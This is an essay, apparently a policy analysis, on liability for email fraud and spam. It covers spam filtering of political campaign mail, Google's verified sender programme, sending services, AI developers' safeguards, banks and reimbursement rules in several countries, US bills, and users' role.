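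SURBL probably had a reason for the listing. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that monitors trap addresses, received far more WinRed mail than ActBlue mail. SURBL's chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, described the same pattern and suspected that the senders had bought address lists. Nobody signs up for campaign mail with a trap address, so each hit suggests that someone is sending mail without permission. But a platform whose users send four times as much mail to equally clean lists will also hit about four times as many traps. The report doesn't give trap hits per message, so it can't show how much worse WinRed's lists were.

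The listing may have cost Republicans donations. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who estimated that spam filtering cut first-time donations through WinRed by 75% between 30 June and 15 September 2025. They found an 83% drop on Outlook alone earlier that year. They estimated that the party lost 142,126 first-time donations over the two periods, worth $117 million. That is $823 per lost donation, so the estimate presumably includes what new donors would have given later.

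The summer drop affected Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo together, which suggests a shared cause, such as a blocklist, rather than a political decision at Google. But the SURBL blocklist can't easily explain the whole period. According to emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*, SURBL removed WinRed on 20 August, eight days before Ferguson's letter and almost four weeks before the end of the study period.

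emailexpert accuses Google of giving up accuracy for political convenience. Google says its own protections work best without the list, and outsiders can't check. If the list did add something, every Gmail user now has a slightly weaker defence against fraud of all kinds because of a dispute about campaign mail.

Dropping SURBL didn't end the complaints of bias. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, reported allegations of continued bias from a Republican-aligned test in which accounts opened and clicked on all content equally. This method controls for the test accounts' behaviour but not for other users' spam complaints, which also train Gmail's filter.

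### Verified campaigns

In August 2026 Google announced a programme for political senders, to begin on 8 September. To take part, a campaign or committee must register with an election authority, pass identity and background checks, and keep complaints below 0.3% of its mail over 14 days (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). A committee that sends a million emails in that time can therefore get almost 3,000 complaints and stay in the programme. Google ran a similar pilot in 2022 and ended it in early 2023.

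A news report and an industry guide differ on what verified senders gain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) describes an easier way to bypass the filter. But in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from a company that sells software to campaigns, Cocito (2026) tells senders that the programme is not an allow list and doesn't guarantee a place in the inbox. Google's wording, that verified senders can deliver "policy-compliant and non-abusive messages", fits either reading.

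The Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington called the programme a "VIP lane" and a gift to bad actors. Some Democrats worry about "scam PACs", political committees that raise money and spend little of it on campaigns. Identity checks may not keep them out, because such a committee can be properly registered. The Republican strategist Amanda Elliott expects the programme to show whether her party's emails go to spam because of politics or poor sending practices. The programme could show this if Google published delivery and complaint rates for both parties.

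### Sending services

Sending services can stop some fraud earlier and with less effort than recipients can, because they can see who pays for an account and how it is used. If every new account had been limited to 1,000 messages a day, the fraudster who sent over a million emails in three days in August 2026 would have needed more than 330 accounts.

The limit would also hurt honest customers. A shop that moved 20,000 subscribers from another service could reach only 7,000 of them in its first week. If services had to pay for fraud, they would probably demand identity documents and reject customers who bring in little money but pose some risk, such as small charities. Fraudsters could still use hijacked accounts and infected computers.

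It therefore makes more sense to require services to check new bulk senders than to make them pay for every loss. There is a stronger case for holding a service liable when it ignored clear warnings, such as a new account sending thousands of invoices in another company's name, than when a careful fraudster deceived it.

### AI developers

The main AI developers already forbid this use of their models. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit fraud, scams, spam and impersonation, and Anthropic's prohibit phishing and the generation or distribution of spam. The companies also close accounts. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including political influence and hacking operations as well as scams. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users offered the company's model Claude to people running romance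 scams.

These reports present selected cases, so they can't show how many fraudsters use the models or what share the companies catch. OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. But OpenAI can only count the scams it recognises, and one fraudster's request can produce text for thousands of victims.

The argument for making chatbot developers responsible is that refusing to write a fraudulent message takes almost no effort and happens before anyone receives it. A developer can also notice patterns that a recipient can't, such as one account asking for hundreds of versions of the same payment request. The Reuters test, in which ordinary chatbots wrote phishing emails that some older volunteers clicked on, suggests that developers' safeguards could have been better in 2025.

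However, developers, like filters, have difficulty identifying fraud because a fraudulent invitation can read exactly like a real one. If one in 10,000 requests for a business email came from a fraudster, a safeguard that stopped 90% of those and wrongly refused 1% of the rest would refuse about 111 honest requests for every fraudulent one it stopped. Developers who could be held liable might also keep and inspect more of their users' conversations, or refuse to help security trainers who need realistic examples.

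Open-weight models limit more firmly what refusals can achieve. Anyone can download one and run it on a private machine, where the developer can't see the requests or close an account. Czybik and colleagues produced their personalised emails this way, and a fraudster could do the same. Making the developers of commercial chatbots liable would therefore mostly deter fraudsters who take the easiest route, though there may be many of them.

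### Banks and payment firms

A false invoice can be correct except for the account number, which the bank sees. Many banks can also compare the name on a payment with the name on the receiving account. British banks have offered this check for years, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. The receiving bank knows more, for example that a customer opened an account last week, received $50,000 and is now trying to send it abroad. Stopping that transfer also helps reduce the gang's supply of mules, the people who move stolen money through their accounts.

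One argument against making banks repay victims is that it's unfair, since banks didn't write or deliver the message and the customer may have ignored their warnings. Another is that banks might delay or block too many honest payments. Suppose a fraud costs $2,000, checking a payment costs the bank $1, and each delay costs an honest customer $20 in time and inconvenience. If one payment in a group of 1,000 is fraudulent, a bank that has to repay victims will spend $1,000 on checks to save $2,000, while the delays cost the other 999 customers almost $20,000.

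Four governments have drawn up rules for sharing such losses, and none of them makes the victim's email provider pay under its current plans.

| Rules | Who can have to pay | Email providers | What triggers liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement rules | The sending and receiving payment firms, half each | Not covered | A fraudster tricks a consumer, very small business or small charity into making a payment | In force since October 2024 |
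| EU Payment Services Regulation | Payment firms, and online platforms that must compensate them | Not covered by the platform rule | A fraudster impersonates the customer's bank, a payment firm lacks required safeguards, or a platform leaves up fraud that it knows about | Provisionally agreed in November 2025, with a transition period before it applies |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | Banks first, then telecoms companies | Not covered | The company failed in a listed duty and a phisher made an unauthorised payment | In force since December 2024 |
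| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Companies in sectors that the government designates | Not among the sectors first announced | The company failed to take reasonable steps against scams | Law since February 2025, but duties begin only after designation |

Britain's rules give banks the strongest reason to prevent fraud, because banks must reimburse victims even when the banks did nothing wrong. Banks can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, and the maximum reimbursement is £85,000 per claim. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, payment firms returned 88% of the money lost in eligible cases during the rules' first nine months.

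It is less clear whether fraud has fallen. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported 8% fewer cases of this type in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but 12% higher losses, so the average loss per case rose by about a fifth. The rules also exclude larger companies and payments abroad, so they do little about most business email compromise.

Singapore's framework is much narrower. A bank has to repay a phishing victim only if it failed in a listed duty, such as sending transaction alerts or delaying risky actions for 12 hours after someone sets up a new login device. If the bank met its duties, a telecoms company pays if it failed in its own, which concern text messages. Otherwise the victim bears the loss. This makes costs predictable, but a company has little reason to do more than the list requires. Scam losses in Singapore fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025.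 The framework can explain at most part of that fall, because it excludes payments that victims make themselves, which most of the country's scams involve.

The EU's approach comes closest to covering phishing by email, since it applies to fraudsters who pose as the victim's bank. Its rule for platforms deals with content published on them, such as fraudulent adverts, which doesn't include private email. The European Commission's original proposal asked communications companies to cooperate with banks against the misuse of email addresses, but didn't require them to pay.

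Australia's law comes closest to meeting Calabresi's test, because it can put duties on several of the industries a scam passes through. The government announced banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms, including social media and direct messaging, as the first sectors, and could add email later. Reported Australian scam losses fell by 26% in 2024, but the law can't have caused this because it didn't exist yet.

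### Bills in the US Congress

American banks generally have to refund consumers for electronic payments that a thief made, but not for payments the customer was tricked into making. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which Democrats introduced in 2024, would have required refunds for these payments too, with the cost split between the customer's bank and the bank that received the money. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

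Later bills have focused on the person who commits the fraud. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with AI. The following month, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito introduced a bill that would ban using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Neither bill had passed by the end of 2025.

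Like earlier spam laws, both bills would do little to deter gangs that the police are unlikely to catch. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that a machine wrote the message. But the bills put no pressure on banks or mailbox providers, so they wouldn't lead them to block legitimate payments or email.

### Users

A company's accounts department can prevent some fraud with little effort, because a phone call to the supplier can expose a false change of bank details. A company that skips such calls has a weak case for holding its bank or email provider responsible, particularly if it is large enough to have written procedures.

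Private individuals have much less to gain from constant checking. Americans reported losing $569 million to email fraud in 2025. That is $2.19 for each of roughly 260 million adults, or about five minutes of a person's time at $25 an hour. Following security advice for more than five minutes a year would take time worth more than the reported losses per adult, even if the advice worked perfectly. If actual losses are 16 times higher, as the FTC's highest estimate for all fraud implies, the figure rises to over 80 minutes a year, which still isn't much time for examining every link.

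The best argument for leaving some of the loss with victims is that people who expect to bear all of it will presumably take more care. British payment firms can deduct up to £100 from a claim for this reason. But training experiments suggest that individuals are unlikely to learn to recognise convincing phishing emails. Blaming victims may also make them slower to report the fraud, and a bank can sometimes stop a transfer only if it is told within hours.

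### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

To find out whether refusals by AI developers reduce fraud, researchers could follow groups of fraudsters before and after a developer shuts them out, and measure whether they send less mail or earn less from it. This would be better than counting closed accounts, because a fraudster may move to another model the next day.

Researchers can also measure how liability affects fraud by comparing domestic and foreign transfers from Britain, whose liability rules exclude payments abroad. If fraud by domestic transfer fell and fraud by foreign transfer didn't, the rules probably reduced fraud. But if foreign fraud rose by as much as domestic fraud fell, criminals had switched to foreign transfers.

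Better data wouldn't settle how to weigh lost mail against lost money. Ferguson considers a missing campaign email a possible harm to the voter who expected it. Calabretta held that a few wanted emails in the spam folder don't substantially injure Gmail users, who can still open them. They could agree on how many messages went missing and still disagree about the harm. The $117 million is a similar case, since Republican campaigns lost it but people who never saw the appeal kept it. Some of those people would have wanted to give, while others may have preferred not to be asked.

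Holding providers responsible for fraud also has to be weighed against privacy. A provider that had to repay victims would want to open every attachment, compare each invoice with earlier ones and ask banks about the account numbers. This would catch frauds that current filters miss, but it would also give a few companies a detailed record of who pays whom. End-to-end encryption, which prevents the provider from reading messages, would become a financial risk to any provider that offered it. A small filter on the recipient's device could check the text without sending it to anyone, but it couldn't detect that 10,000 other people had just received the same message unless the devices shared some information.
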